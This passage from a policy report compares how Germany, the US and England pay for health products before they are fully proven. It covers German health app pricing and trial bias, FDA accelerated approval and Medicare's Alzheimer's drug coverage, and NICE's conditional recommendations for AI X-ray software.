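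For example, Oviva Direkt's highest initial price was €445 for 90 days, its trial period lasted 21 months, and its negotiated price is €220.90. If 1,000 patients had activated it in the first year and another 1,000 between the 13th month and the end of the trial period, all at €445, insurers would have paid €445,000 for each group. The maker would have kept all the money for the first group and refunded €224.10 per patient, or €224,100, for the second.

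If BfArM had removed the app instead, the maker would have lost its income from insurers. At the same time, it would have owed the full €445,000 for the second group, because the price from the 13th month would normally be zero.

A maker is supposed to hold reserves for these refunds. If it becomes insolvent without them, insurers may lose some or all of the money it owes them. Nine makers had filed for insolvency by the end of 2025, and GKV-Spitzenverband estimates that more than €25 million in claims is at risk on removed apps alone.

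The most expensive case it describes is sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine. BfArM listed it provisionally in October 2022 and removed it 24 months later because it saw no proof of a positive care effect. The maker went to court and won an interim order that put the app back on the list. Insolvency proceedings against the company began in February 2025, but insurers had to keep paying €690 per course. A higher court's decision ended the listing in January 2026. Insurers may have claims of more than €10 million, which they do not expect to recover.

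Across the whole scheme, insurers had paid €119 million more than they would have at negotiated prices. Of this, €56 million was for first-year use and is not refundable. The other €63 million was for later use, for which makers owe or have paid refunds.

Price caps do little to restrain first-year prices. The caps are calculated only from the prices that makers set themselves, so higher prices raise the caps. In metabolic disease, for example, the cap rose from €513.90 in late 2023 to €795.60 in late 2025. A cap applies only to apps with more than 2,000 activations in their first year, and apps whose main function relies on AI are exempt.

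Another weakness is that negotiated prices do not depend on how much benefit a maker has shown, as Sippli and colleagues note. Makers' initial prices have ranged from €119 to €2,077.40, but all 40 negotiated prices are between €185 and €260. The insomnia app somnio, with a negotiated price of €224.99, had the largest reported standardised effect in their review, at 1.79. The depression app deprexis, at €228, had a reported effect of 0.39 in the larger of its two trials. Effects on different illnesses are not strictly comparable, and somnio's trial had only 56 patients. Still, a maker has little financial reason to run a better trial than BfArM requires.

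### What the trials tested

Sippli and colleagues reviewed 23 trials behind 21 permanently listed apps. All were randomised, which is more than BfArM asks for, and all found a statistically significant benefit on a main outcome. The reviewers rated all 23 trials at high risk of bias.

Patients nearly always knew whether they had the app. *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications (DiGAs)* (Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review of 39 trials, 29 of which were unblinded or did not report whether they were blinded. Lack of blinding matters most when patients judge the result themselves, as they did in almost all the trials Sippli and colleagues examined. Someone who has spent three months on an app may report less anxiety partly because they expect to feel better.

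The usual control group makes this problem worse. In 22 of 36 trials, it consisted of people on a waiting list for the app. People waiting for help may rate their condition as worse than they otherwise would, which would make the app look better. These trials also cannot show whether the app works as well as another treatment the doctor could have offered.

Many participants dropped out, especially from the app groups. Sippli and colleagues found average dropout of 21.7% in the app groups and 11.8% in the comparison groups. In the trial of a stop-smoking app, the figures were 53.5% and 32.3%. If 30 of 100 people improve and 40 of the others leave, counting only those who remain raises the success rate from 30% to 50%. Good statistical methods can reduce this distortion, but most of the trials did not show that their results were free of bias from missing data.

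Oviva Direkt's trial avoided one of these problems because staff weighed the participants. After three months, the app group had lost 2.9 kg more than the control group. But a quarter of the app group had dropped out, compared with about a tenth of the control group, and the control group was on a waiting list.

*PD19 Next Generation Methods* (Kolominsky-Rabas and Dietzel, 2025) reached the same conclusion about the trials of six apps. The reviews examined some of the same trials, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation. A high risk of bias means that an app's true benefit could be much smaller than the trial reported, not that the app is useless. Eight of the 23 trials also did not check whether the benefit lasted.

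### Gaming and permitted weakness

Most of these weaknesses come from the rules, under which BfArM accepts waiting-list controls, questionnaires and short studies. No authority names the comparator and outcomes for apps in advance, as Germany's Federal Joint Committee does when it assesses the added benefit of new drugs.

Blinding is difficult partly because of the nature of the apps. Sippli and colleagues think convincing sham apps would be hard to make and probably a poor test, but one publication reviewed by Zapp and colleagues recommends them. Six of the 39 trials used an active control, so better comparators are possible.

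High first-year prices are also mainly due to the rules, which let makers set them freely whether or not their apps were proven. Makers did not charge more for unproven apps. The initial price averaged about €539 for apps that entered provisionally and €564 for those that had proof from the start.

Some of the trials' flaws were avoidable. Sippli and colleagues rated five trials at high risk of bias for not reporting all their outcomes or analyses, and they could find no published protocol to check the results against for 11 studies. These gaps would let a maker report only its most flattering results, but they could also be due to carelessness.

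The clearest gaming is in marketing. GKV-Spitzenverband reports that some makers advertised "clinically confirmed" effectiveness while their apps were still provisional. Others work with telemedicine companies to offer "prescription services", in which a patient fills in a short online questionnaire and then has a video appointment with a doctor who has never met them. The doctor issues a certificate that the patient can send to the insurer. Some makers also request certificates from medical practices on patients' behalf, sometimes with the app's name already filled in. GKV-Spitzenverband represents the insurers, so it is an interested party, and it does not say how many prescriptions came about in these ways.

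Even this conduct is partly a result of the rules. German law bans advertising prescription medicines to the public but allows it for apps. Prescriptions for apps do not state a diagnosis, so insurers cannot check whether a patient has the illness the app treats.

### Updates after listing

Unlike a drug, an app can change during its own trial. Germany handles this by asking what a change affects. The current definition is in the Bundesministerium für Gesundheit's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2026), an ordinance that the health ministry issued in January. A change is significant if it alters the information in the directory, or if it has a substantial influence on any of the following:

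- the app's safety, functioning or quality
- data protection and security
- the proof of its positive care effect, including the group of patients it covers.

The maker must notify BfArM of any significant change, and BfArM decides whether to amend or end the listing. Minor and editorial corrections to the directory require only a simple notice, which the maker can send up to four times a year. A routine bug fix needs no new decision if it involves neither a significant change nor a correction to the directory.

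This test is sensible because a small change to the code can matter more than a complete redesign of the screens. But the maker has to apply it first, often without new data. If a depression course replaced its written exercises with a chatbot, the old trial would clearly no longer apply to the product. If the maker later replaced the chatbot's language model with a newer one, it would be less clear whether the trial still applied, and the definition contains no numerical threshold for deciding.

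The ordinance also requires makers of permanently listed apps to report regularly on how long and how often patients use them and how many give up. A patient on a 90-day course counts as having given up after three weeks without use. The first reports are due in April 2027, and results on patients' satisfaction and self-reported health follow in April 2028. BfArM will publish the main results for any app with at least 200 users in a quarter, and must now also publish its reasons for removing an app.

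Such figures could show that patients started abandoning an app after an update. Like Medicare's heart valve registry, they lack a comparison group, so they cannot show that the app made anyone healthier. The makers collect the data themselves, and patients can decline to answer the questions about their health.

These reports are meant to support outcome-based pay. Since 1 January 2026, price agreements must include a results-based component, although the first data will arrive more than 15 months after that date. Insurers and makers both opposed the change as bureaucratic, and an industry statement, *Vier Jahre DiGA-Rahmenvereinbarung* (2026), called the measurement rules superfluous. Their shared opposition is a weak argument against publication, because they would have to do the extra work, while patients and doctors would learn for the first time how many people give up on each app.

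### The makers' reply

Makers dispute the insurers' account of the scheme. Oviva's *Neuer GKV-Bericht* (2026) treats the growth of its obesity app as evidence of unmet need, while the insurers attribute it to aggressive marketing. Both explanations could be true, and the billing data cannot be used to distinguish them because the data contain no diagnoses. BVMed, the medical technology association, told E-HEALTH-COM (2026) that the insurers' report concentrates on cost and leaves out what apps contribute to a patient's overall care.

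The app makers' association defends the evidence. SVDGV (2025) cited the conversion of more than two-thirds of provisional apps to permanent listing as confirmation that the fast track works. The insurers later reported a similar share, 68%, but only among apps that had reached a decision. In the association's following report, *DiGA-Report 2025*, Meskendahl and Bachmann (2026) add that permanently listed apps have consistently been backed by randomised trials. This is a fair answer to the claim that the apps have no evidence, but randomisation does not fix a weak comparator or a high dropout rate.

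The makers' best argument is against cutting the prices of apps that have passed. A draft of the government's 2026 savings law would have lowered app prices in steps as sales rose. SVDGV objected that the case for price cuts had rested on the lack of proof during the trial period, so it didn't apply to apps that had since supplied that proof. It proposed negotiated volume agreements instead, like those planned for medicines.

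The insurers want to go much further. *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (August 2026), published by AOK-Bundesverband, the association of one of Germany's largest groups of insurers, calls for an end to the current trial period and to manufacturers' freedom to set first-year prices. It also proposes that patients test an app for at least 14 days.

Without provisional listing, some of the 34 apps that BfArM later confirmed might never have reached patients. Only 14 of the 74 apps had sufficient proof on their first day. The makers of the 34 would have had to pay for their trials without income from insurers, and Zapp and colleagues warn that makers already struggle to finance good studies.

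Free pricing is much harder to defend, and Germany could end it without ending provisional listing. Insurers could pay a low price during the trial period and a supplement afterwards if the maker shows that the app works. They would then not have to recover money from makers that fail to do so.

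## Accelerated approval and the Alzheimer's antibodies

German insurers pay for some health apps before the makers have proved that they work, but those apps are already legally on sale. The FDA takes a similar risk one step earlier when it grants accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug before proving that it works. In 2021 the FDA granted this approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, although the agency's own advisers had rejected the evidence for it. Medicare then declined to pay for the drug outside a randomised trial.

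### A surrogate now, a trial later

The FDA set up accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, so that patients would not have to wait for trials that counted deaths. A drug can qualify if it treats a serious condition, offers an advantage over existing treatments and improves a surrogate outcome that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink, or the time before the disease gets worse (progression-free survival). Researchers can measure both long before they know whether patients live longer. But a drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient, much as an AI system can score well on a test and perform poorly in real use.

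The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, or the company does not run it properly, the FDA can withdraw the approval. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* (Cherla, Naci and colleagues, 2021) points out that in the meantime the drug formally counts as fully approved.

Withdrawing an accelerated approval can take years. The FDA gave accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not force Makena off the market until 2023.

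### How often the proof arrived

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, JAMA, 2024) reports that the FDA granted 129 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs between 2013 and 2023. Of the 46 that were more than five years old, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, ten had been withdrawn, and seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

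Only 20 of the 46 drugs (43%) had helped patients live longer or better in a confirmatory trial. At least nine of the 29 conversions therefore happened without such a result. The study also looked at the grounds for all 48 conversions over the decade:

| Main basis for regular approval | Conversions |
|---|---|
| Longer survival | 19 |
| Longer progression-free survival | 21 |
| Tumour shrinkage, with or without data on how long it lasted | 7 |
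| Converted despite a negative trial | 1 |

The FDA therefore often accepted a second surrogate as confirmation of the first. The other drugs may still be useful. Delaying a tumour's growth can delay symptoms, and patients in a control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which can hide a gain in survival. But patients and payers still did not know whether most of these drugs met the goal that had justified approving them early.

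Confirmatory trials also run late. In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 accelerated approvals, for all kinds of drugs, had unfinished trials. Of these, 35 had at least one trial past its planned completion date, four of them by more than five years. Medicare and Medicaid had spent over $18 billion in four years on 18 of the drugs with overdue trials.

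Congress tightened the rules that December. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and companies must report their progress every six months. The law also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. In draft guidance in January 2025, the FDA proposed that a trial should generally count as under way only once it has started enrolling patients. Recruitment is easier before approval, because patients have less reason to risk a placebo once they can get the drug from their own doctor. It is too soon to judge the reform by the JAMA study's method, because no approval granted under the new rules is five years old yet.

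### How England treated the same drugs

Cherla and colleagues studied what happened in England to 93 cancer drug uses that had received accelerated approval in the US between 1992 and 2017. Six had since left the US market. The European regulator reviewed 73 of the other 87 for a similar use and authorised 68, so it rarely disagreed with the US regulator.

NICE was somewhat stricter. It evaluated 52 of the 68 authorised uses, recommended 45 and refused seven. But 86% of the recommendations came with a confidential discount, a narrower group of patients or a demand for more evidence. Of the 42 uses that were not routinely available in England, 30 lacked a decision from the European regulator or NICE. The European regulator had not assessed 14 of them for a similar use. It had authorised the other 16, but NICE had not reached a decision on them by the end of the study.

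NICE did not have much better evidence than the FDA. It relied on the same surrogate in 27 of its 45 recommendations, and 43 of the 52 uses it evaluated had no data at the time showing longer survival. Its main advantage was that it could respond to weak evidence by asking for a lower price or restricting use.

NICE also weighed benefit against price. Two of the seven refusals were for drugs that extended life but that NICE judged too expensive for the benefit: carfilzomib for multiple myeloma, which extended median survival from 40.4 to 48.3 months, and cetuximab for bowel cancer. By contrast, the evidence for bevacizumab in breast cancer was weak, and its price was also high. It slightly delayed the growth of the disease without improving quality of life, and cost more than £82,000 per QALY. The FDA eventually withdrew its approval for that use, while the European regulator kept its own.

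### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two identical trials in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. When Biogen analysed more data, it found that a high dose slowed decline by 22% in one trial, but the other trial showed no benefit.

The FDA asked its outside advisers to review the evidence in November 2020. Ten of the 11 voted that it was not reasonable to treat the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA did not ask them whether lower amyloid could serve as a surrogate. On 7 June 2021 it approved the drug on that basis and gave Biogen until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial. Three advisers resigned in protest. One was Aaron Kesselheim, who co-wrote both cancer studies above,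 so that research comes partly from a prominent critic of the FDA's decision.

Biogen first priced the drug at $56,000 a year and later halved the price. Most people with Alzheimer's are old enough for Medicare, so its coverage decision mattered more than any other insurer's. CMS, which runs Medicare, opened a review five weeks after the approval. The *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Tracking Sheet* states that Medicare does not consider cost in such reviews. In January 2022, CMS (2022) proposed to pay for any FDA-approved antibody against amyloid only if the patient was in a qualifying clinical trial. The American Hospital Association (2022) reported that Lee Fleisher, CMS's chief medical officer, said the treatment had potential but could also cause harm ranging from headaches and falls to more serious complications.

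### Medicare's two routes to payment

The proposal covered the whole class of drugs, including some still in trials. Eli Lilly, Eisai and Genentech objected that their antibodies would soon have better evidence, according to Pink Sheet's *Not All mABs For Alzheimer's Are Created Equal, Manufacturers Tell Medicare*. Lilly and Eisai turned out to be right, but Genentech's antibody, gantenerumab, failed in two large trials later that year. Pink Sheet's *Aduhelm Medicare Coverage* reported that more than 70 House Republicans also objected and asked how CMS would work with the FDA.

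CMS softened its position somewhat in its final rule of 7 April 2022, which set two levels of evidence according to the type of FDA approval. If the FDA had approved an antibody based on a surrogate, Medicare would pay for it only within a randomised trial. If the FDA had relied on a direct measure of patients' health, Medicare would pay within a "prospective comparative study", which could collect data through a registry, according to NeurologyLive.

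This sensibly connected the two decisions, because the payer asked for the additional evidence that the regulator had not required before approval. Patients could also have joined Biogen's confirmatory trial, so one study could have served both agencies. But Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024 and ended the trial before it could show whether the drug worked.

Lecanemab, made by Eisai, exposed a fault in the rule. Its main randomised trial, published in November 2022, enrolled 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's and found that the drug slowed decline. The FDA approved lecanemab in January 2023, but at first through the accelerated route, based on its reduction of amyloid. Medicare therefore kept it under the stricter condition despite the published trial. The Alzheimer's Association's *Final and Formal Request for Reconsideration of National Coverage Determination* (2022) had asked CMS to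 drop the evidence conditions for FDA-approved antibodies. CMS declined in February 2023, saying it regretted that the decision "could not be more favorable".

The FDA converted lecanemab to regular approval on 6 July 2023, and CMS opened its registry the same day. Patients had waited six months because Medicare's rule depended on the type of approval rather than the available evidence. Lilly's donanemab avoided this delay because the FDA gave it regular approval in July 2024 without first granting accelerated approval.

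### What the registry can and cannot show

Doctors can use the CMS registry for free. They enter data when treatment begins and then every six months for up to two years, according to Pink Sheet's *Broader Medicare Coverage For Leqembi Begins As CMS-Backed Registry Opens For Business*. CMS (2023) promised them a "short, easy-to-use data submission". That makes it easier for small clinics to take part, but Pink Sheet's *Medicare’s Alzheimer’s Drug Registry* warned that the data might be too limited to answer the agency's main questions.

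*The Federal Role in Bringing Breakthrough Treatments to Patients* (Hodes, Buracchio and Ling, 2026) lists three questions CMS wants answered: whether the drugs meaningfully slow decline in ordinary practice, whether their benefits and harms depend on the patient, the clinician and the setting, and how those benefits and harms change over time.

Like the heart valve registry, this one records only treated patients, so researchers cannot answer the first question from it alone. In lecanemab's trial, patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months, compared with 1.66 points on placebo, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27%. Suppose patients in the registry worsen by 1.4 points over the same period. If similar untreated patients would have worsened by 1.9 points, the drug reduced the decline by 0.5 points, slightly more than in the trial, but if they would also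 have worsened by 1.4 points, the drug had no effect.

Doctors can learn more about harm from the registry, though how much depends on the side effect. Scans showed brain swelling in 12.6% of trial patients on lecanemab and 1.7% of those on placebo, so most of the swelling seen in a registry would be due to the drug. Small bleeds and related signs of bleeding appeared in 17.3% of patients on the drug and 9.0% of those on placebo, so about half of the cases seen in treated patients might have occurred anyway.

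Researchers can also use a registry to compare groups of treated patients, for instance to see whether people on blood thinners have more serious bleeds. Comparing how much the groups benefit is harder, since one might have declined faster than another without treatment. Following patients for two years also provides little evidence about an illness that often lasts much longer.

Medicare could look for untreated patients in its own payment records and compare their deaths and hospital stays with those of treated patients. But the records do not normally include memory test results, and the two groups differ because doctors must confirm that patients have amyloid in the brain before treating them, and many people with other serious illnesses are poor candidates for the drug. CMS has approved three other studies, including one at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center whose title indicates a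 comparison. However, Hodes and colleagues say that a study without a comparison group can satisfy an evidence condition, so Medicare may collect a great deal of data and still not learn whether the drugs work as well in ordinary clinics as in trials.

### Licensed in Britain but not funded

Britain's regulator, the MHRA, licensed lecanemab in August 2024 and donanemab that October. It relied on trials in which both drugs slowed decline, not on amyloid alone. NICE published draft guidance refusing each drug on the day it was licensed, and in June 2025 it refused both in its final draft guidance.

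NICE accepted that the drugs could delay progression from mild to moderate disease by about four to six months. But the NHS would have to pay for the drugs, regular infusions, and scans to check for swelling and bleeding. In its first draft on donanemab, NICE put the cost at five to six times what it normally considers acceptable.

The refusals went to appeal, and NICE's committees then reconsidered the drugs. Marshall (2026), in *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs*, reports that by 30 July 2026 the committees had met for a fourth time and both companies were in talks with NICE. NICE's higher cost threshold helps the companies only a little. A treatment that costs five to six times the old threshold still costs four to five times the new one, so the companies would need a much lower price or a more favourable estimate of the benefit.

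| Drug | US permission | Medicare payment | UK permission | NHS funding in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab | Accelerated approval, 2021; Biogen gave it up in 2024 | Only in randomised trials | Never licensed | None |
| Lecanemab | Accelerated, then regular approval, 2023 | With a registry or other approved study | Licensed, 2024 | Not routine |
| Donanemab | Regular approval, 2024 | With a registry or other approved study | Licensed, 2024 | Not routine |

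In November 2026, former prime minister David Cameron joined 48 dementia specialists and former health ministers in calling for a dedicated dementia drugs fund, according to BriefTea's *David Cameron Demands NHS Ends Dementia Drug Block*. Cameron's government set up the first Cancer Drugs Fund, which spent hundreds of millions of pounds a year and produced little evidence. A dementia fund could repeat that mistake unless it has a comparison group and a date for an exit decision.

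Other European countries have made similar choices. Spain's pricing commission rejected appeals from Eisai and Lilly in October and kept both drugs out of public funding, according to Redacción Médica's *Sanidad mantiene su rechazo a financiar los fármacos para el alzhéimer* (2026). *Medicinrådet anbefaler ikke medicin mod Alzheimers* (Lassen, 2026) reports that Denmark's medicines council decided in late November against recommending Alzheimer's medicine, and that its concerns included the risk of serious side effects.

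### Protection or obstruction

Aducanumab is the best example for supporters of a second decision. The FDA approved it on a surrogate endpoint after one trial had succeeded and an identical one had failed. Without Medicare's restriction on coverage, hundreds of thousands of people might have taken a drug that can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. At the original price, treating 500,000 patients would have cost $28 billion a year. The restriction also kept a proper trial possible.

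Medicare was only partly responsible for keeping aducanumab out of routine care, because doctors' own doubts were already limiting its use before CMS proposed any restrictions. Several large hospitals, including the Cleveland Clinic, refused to give the drug in the summer of 2021, and Biogen sold only about $3 million worth that year.

The opposing argument is that Congress gave the FDA the job of deciding whether drugs are safe and effective, including when to accept a surrogate. If Medicare won't pay until a company has direct proof, accelerated approval is worth little to most older patients, because they can legally buy the drug but few can afford it. The argument is stronger for lecanemab and donanemab, which have had regular approval for years. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Alzheimer’s Drugs Deserve a Second Opinion* (2026) calls the registry a significant barrier, particularly in rural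 areas where no nearby clinician takes part.

Medicare's caution has also affected people it does not insure. In *Biden-Era Policy Drives Alzheimer's Drug Coverage Denials*, Wilcox (2026) writes that nine private insurers class the drugs as experimental or investigational, and blames the registry condition. Wilcox works for Patients Rising, an advocacy group that wants the condition removed, and the insurers may have had other reasons. But in *Designing a Better Managed Care Benefit for Alzheimer's Disease*, Gallacher (2026) reports that a panel of clinicians also described private insurers refusing coverage, including for a 58-year-old with confirmed disease. Insurers have an incentive to focus only on the doubt in a conditional endorsement, whereas the surveys described earlier suggested that people might notice only the praise.

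The two sides disagree more about the value of the benefit than about its size. The USC Schaeffer Center article says that 18 months of treatment delays loss of function by five to six months, which is close to NICE's estimate. The article calls that delay meaningful and says longer treatment should bring longer delays. NICE judged that the benefit did not justify what other NHS patients would lose. A regulator could be right that the drugs work, and NICE could still be right to refuse them at that price.

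Medicare cannot use that defence, because it says cost plays no part in its decision. It has to justify keeping the registry by what it still expects to learn. CMS wrote in August 2024 guidance that evidence conditions should be time-limited, yet in August 2026 Hodes and colleagues still presented the 2022 rule as current, with no end date. The conflicting evidence on aducanumab justified requiring a randomised trial. Making access to lecanemab and donanemab depend indefinitely on a registry is much harder to justify, because the registry has no comparison group and so cannot be used to answer the first question Medicare asked.

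## AI products in the NHS: evidence tiers and early-use recommendations

In England, permission and endorsement are already separate for medical AI. A company needs a mark showing that its product meets the rules for medical devices, which the MHRA oversees. NICE can then judge whether the NHS should use the product. When NICE lets hospitals use AI on incomplete evidence, it names the gaps and, unlike Medicare with the Alzheimer's antibodies, sets a time limit. But no AI product is known to have reached the decision that ends this period of early use. Ministers are also paying to put one kind of AI into every NHS trust, although NICE has restricted it to research.

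### What each evidence tier demands

NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, last updated 2022) sorts digital products into three evidence tiers by intended purpose. Products that pose a greater risk to patients need stronger evidence.

| Tier | What the product does | Example | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saves money or staff time, with no measurable effect on individual patients' health | Software that manages non-clinical staffing | A successful pilot in UK care |
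| B | Helps people communicate, keep a health diary or live more healthily | A symptom diary | A successful pilot, and a process for keeping health information reliable |
| C | Informs or guides care, diagnoses or treats | Software that reads brain scans after a stroke | A successful pilot, and studies of effectiveness |

The framework has 21 standards. Seventeen apply to every tier and cover matters such as safety, bias, data quality and the effect on budgets. Three more apply to tiers B and C. The last applies only to tier C and is the most demanding, because it requires the company to show that the product is effective.

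The evidence required varies within tier C. For a product that only informs later decisions, a study of test accuracy or an evaluation in ordinary use can be enough. A product that guides care or makes a diagnosis needs at least one high-quality study. A product that treats patients needs a study in which researchers introduce it and compare it with current NHS care, preferably a randomised trial. NICE accepts less uncertainty if a mistake could cause death or long-term disability. It also warns that test accuracy, a surrogate outcome here, does not by itself show that patients benefit.

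A product's tier depends on what it does, not what it is called. Triage software is in tier A if it only allocates non-clinical resources, but in tier C if it uses patients' symptoms to decide who gets care first. Companies, evaluators and NICE have disagreed about where some "operational efficiency" products belong. Companies have a reason to prefer tier A, because they would not have to prove effectiveness.

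The framework is not compulsory, and an NHS buyer can ignore it.

### Early value assessment

NICE has a quicker process, called early value assessment, for promising products that lack the evidence for routine use. A committee can allow hospitals to use a product while the company gathers evidence, restrict it to research, or turn it down. The first option is a conditional endorsement, much like managed access for medicines. NICE usually assesses products for the same use together, which makes it easier to see which companies have evidence.

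### Fractures on X-rays

In urgent care, the nurse or doctor treating the patient often reads the X-ray first. The definitive report from a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer can arrive days or weeks later. For NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (January 2025), a committee considered five products that help with the first reading.

NICE allowed hospitals to use four AI products that help detect fractures on X-rays (BoneView, RBfracture, Rayvolve and TechCare Alert) for two years while the companies gathered evidence. It restricted a fifth, qMSK, to research because nobody had published a study comparing staff who used it with staff who did not.

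The committee had 16 studies of the other four products, 13 of which covered only BoneView or only RBfracture. The main studies measured sensitivity, the share of real fractures that readers found.

| Product | Readers | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoneView | Emergency physicians | 61% | 74% |
| RBfracture | Emergency care staff | 74% | 83% |
| Rayvolve | Emergency care staff | 79% | 94% |
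| TechCare Alert | Radiologists | 92% | 95% |

None of the main studies found that AI reduced specificity, the share of people without a fracture whom readers correctly cleared. But most of the 16 studies were retrospective, and none took place in a UK urgent care centre. Readers typically saw an X-ray without the patient or case notes, and clinical experts told the committee that these readers did worse than staff would in practice.

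How much AI helps depends on how many fractures clinicians miss without it. In the BoneView study, AI helped doctors find 13 more of every 100 fractures. NICE also cites research in which clinicians missed or delayed the diagnosis of about 3% to 10% of fractures. If staff miss only 10 of every 100, AI can help them find at most 10 more.

Rayvolve's results also depended on the version tested. In one study its specificity was 67% to 75%, compared with 87% for unaided readers. At those rates, Rayvolve would wrongly flag 25 to 33 of every 100 people without a fracture, and unaided readers would wrongly flag 13. In an economic model using those figures, Rayvolve reduced overall health across the NHS once its costs were counted. The manufacturer replied that the researchers had used an outdated algorithm. After considering a second study with better results, the committee decided that Rayvolve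 could still be cost-effective. That was reasonable for a provisional decision, but a company could make the same objection to almost any unfavourable study of frequently updated software.

The committee accepted these weaknesses mainly because it considered the risk low. A clinician still makes the treatment decision, and the later radiology report can catch a fracture that both the clinician and the software missed. The committee was more worried that staff would come to rely on the software and lose skill, so it suggested that they read each X-ray before looking at the AI's result.

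NICE attached conditions to the endorsement. Companies must have agreements in place to collect the evidence and must contact NICE every year to confirm progress. NICE may withdraw the guidance if they do not. The evidence must cover:

- how accurately urgent care staff read X-rays with and without AI, including in different groups of patients
- whether AI changes treatment or the number of referrals to fracture clinics
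- what happens to patients whose fractures staff miss
- how often the software fails, and whether staff using it overlook other conditions
- what it costs to install.

The last item is important. The economic model assumed £1 per scan because some companies had not given a price, and experts' estimates of a hospital's set-up costs ranged from £1,200 to £120,000. If the two years run from publication, the companies' evidence is due in January 2027.

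### Lung cancer on chest X-rays

NICE was much stricter about AI that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays requested by GPs. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) covered 14 products and restricted them all to research. One has since left the UK market.

The committee found no evidence for ten of the 14 products. At first, its reviewers found no studies of patients GPs had sent for an X-ray. They then widened the search and found 11 studies, all retrospective. Six compared specialists using AI with specialists working alone, but did not make clear who had referred the patients. The other five tested the software without a specialist, which is not how the NHS would use it, and only one of those five was in patients referred by GPs.

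Where the patients come from matters because most people whose GP orders a chest X-ray do not have lung cancer. Hospital patients are more likely to have it, often at a later stage when it is easier to see. Software that does well on hospital patients could therefore miss early cancers in GP patients. It could also flag many healthy people for CT scans, which would cause anxiety and lengthen the queue for people who need one.

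Companies also promote these products as a way to save radiologists time. None of the studies suggested that radiologists read X-rays faster with AI, and none measured the time to a CT scan or a diagnosis. The committee thought the most promising use was identifying normal X-rays with high confidence, but it had little evidence on that either.

The two decisions are consistent. Fracture software had been tested in studies of people reading X-rays with its help, and a specialist's report would follow its use. Chest X-ray software would influence the specialist's report, so a mistake would be less likely to be caught. However, NICE set no deadline for new evidence on the chest X-ray products, and the research restriction did not require companies to supply any. Hospitals already using these products could continue under "an appropriate evaluation framework", provided a clinician also reviewed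 each X-ray.

### A negative trial and a national roll-out

Researchers have since run the kind of trial the committee wanted. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues tested whether AI could speed up diagnosis by moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. They used version 4.0 of qXR, one of the 13 products, at five NHS trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. University College London Hospitals led the trial and describes it as the largest randomised trial of its kind (UCLH, 2026).

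When AI reordered the X-rays, the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But the 558 patients with lung cancer did not get their diagnosis significantly faster, and their cancer was at a similar stage at diagnosis. ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026) gives the median wait for a CT scan as 53 days in both groups. The 13 hours saved are about 1% of that wait, so a faster report could make little difference while the wait for the scan stayed the same. The researchers concluded that hospitals should not use AI to reorder X-rays in this setting, as AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* reports.

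Eleven weeks after the trial appeared, the government announced £20 million to put AI chest X-ray tools in every NHS trust in England by 2029. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) calls the technology "proven" and says half of trusts already have it. According to the announcement, radiologists using the tools analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight days previously for the most complex cases. That comparison has no control group and seems to compare an average with a figure for the hardest cases.

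The trial tested one product and one function and left the rest of the pathway unchanged, so it does not show that the roll-out is a mistake. The government also describes the tools as a "second pair of eyes", and AI might help radiologists spot cancers they would otherwise miss. But the press release cites no trial showing that it does, and NICE's restriction still applies.

NICE notes that the health department announced a £21 million fund for AI diagnostics in June 2023, three months before the chest X-ray guidance, with evaluations planned at the hospitals that received money. Those evaluations may satisfy NICE's condition for hospitals already using the software, but extending the software to every trust goes well beyond letting existing users continue. The NHS has also posted a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, asking suppliers for information to help plan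 the purchase of software for this use.

The NHS must normally fund a medicine that NICE recommends, but evidently nothing stops ministers from paying for an AI product that NICE has not recommended. Ministers acknowledged that the first Cancer Drugs Fund paid for drugs NICE had rejected, but the announcement about chest X-rays does not describe the roll-out as an exception to NICE's advice.

### No confirmed exit decision

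As of early December 2026, no AI product is publicly known to have completed the cycle of early recommendation, evidence collection and exit decision. The fracture products are the closest to a deadline. NICE has renumbered its guidance on them but has not changed the recommendations.

It is also unclear how firm the deadline is. The guidance says companies should submit their evidence after two years and NICE will then review it. But NICE's current overview says only that a review will happen if new evidence is likely to change the recommendations. On that wording, a company that collected nothing useful might never trigger a review. Germany's rules for health apps, by contrast, make removal the default.

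In March 2026, NICE revised the evidence plan for AI that assesses skin lesions but left the recommendations unchanged. In late 2026, it published a plan for generating evidence and draft guidance recommending five AI tools for detecting prostate cancer. This looks like the start of another conditional endorsement.

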